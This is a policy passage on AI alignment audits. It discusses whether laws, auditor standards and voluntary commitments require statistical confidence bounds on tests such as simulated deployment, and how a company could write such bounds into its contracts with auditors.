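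OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) gives statistical evidence a clearer role. It covers fixed tests, monitoring, adversarial audits and simulated deployment. Of these, simulated deployment, which Williams and colleagues tested, is the closest to statistical model checking.

The rules around such audits deal largely with who conducts them and what developers disclose. OpenAI (2026) relates its safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for General Purpose AI. It also supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Its summaries of these rules don't make clear whether any of them requires a confidence bound on conversational tests. A law can require an independent assessment without specifying a sample size or confidence level, so compliance alone doesn't mean that a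 bound exists.

Voluntary commitments also leave room for a confidence bound. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Transluce will use a standard called AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Singapore's pilot also led to a testing kit for businesses, which Singapore's Economic Development Board describes as voluntary guidelines. A company that wants a confidence bound can write the property, the limit, the confidence level and the disclosures into its contract with the auditor.
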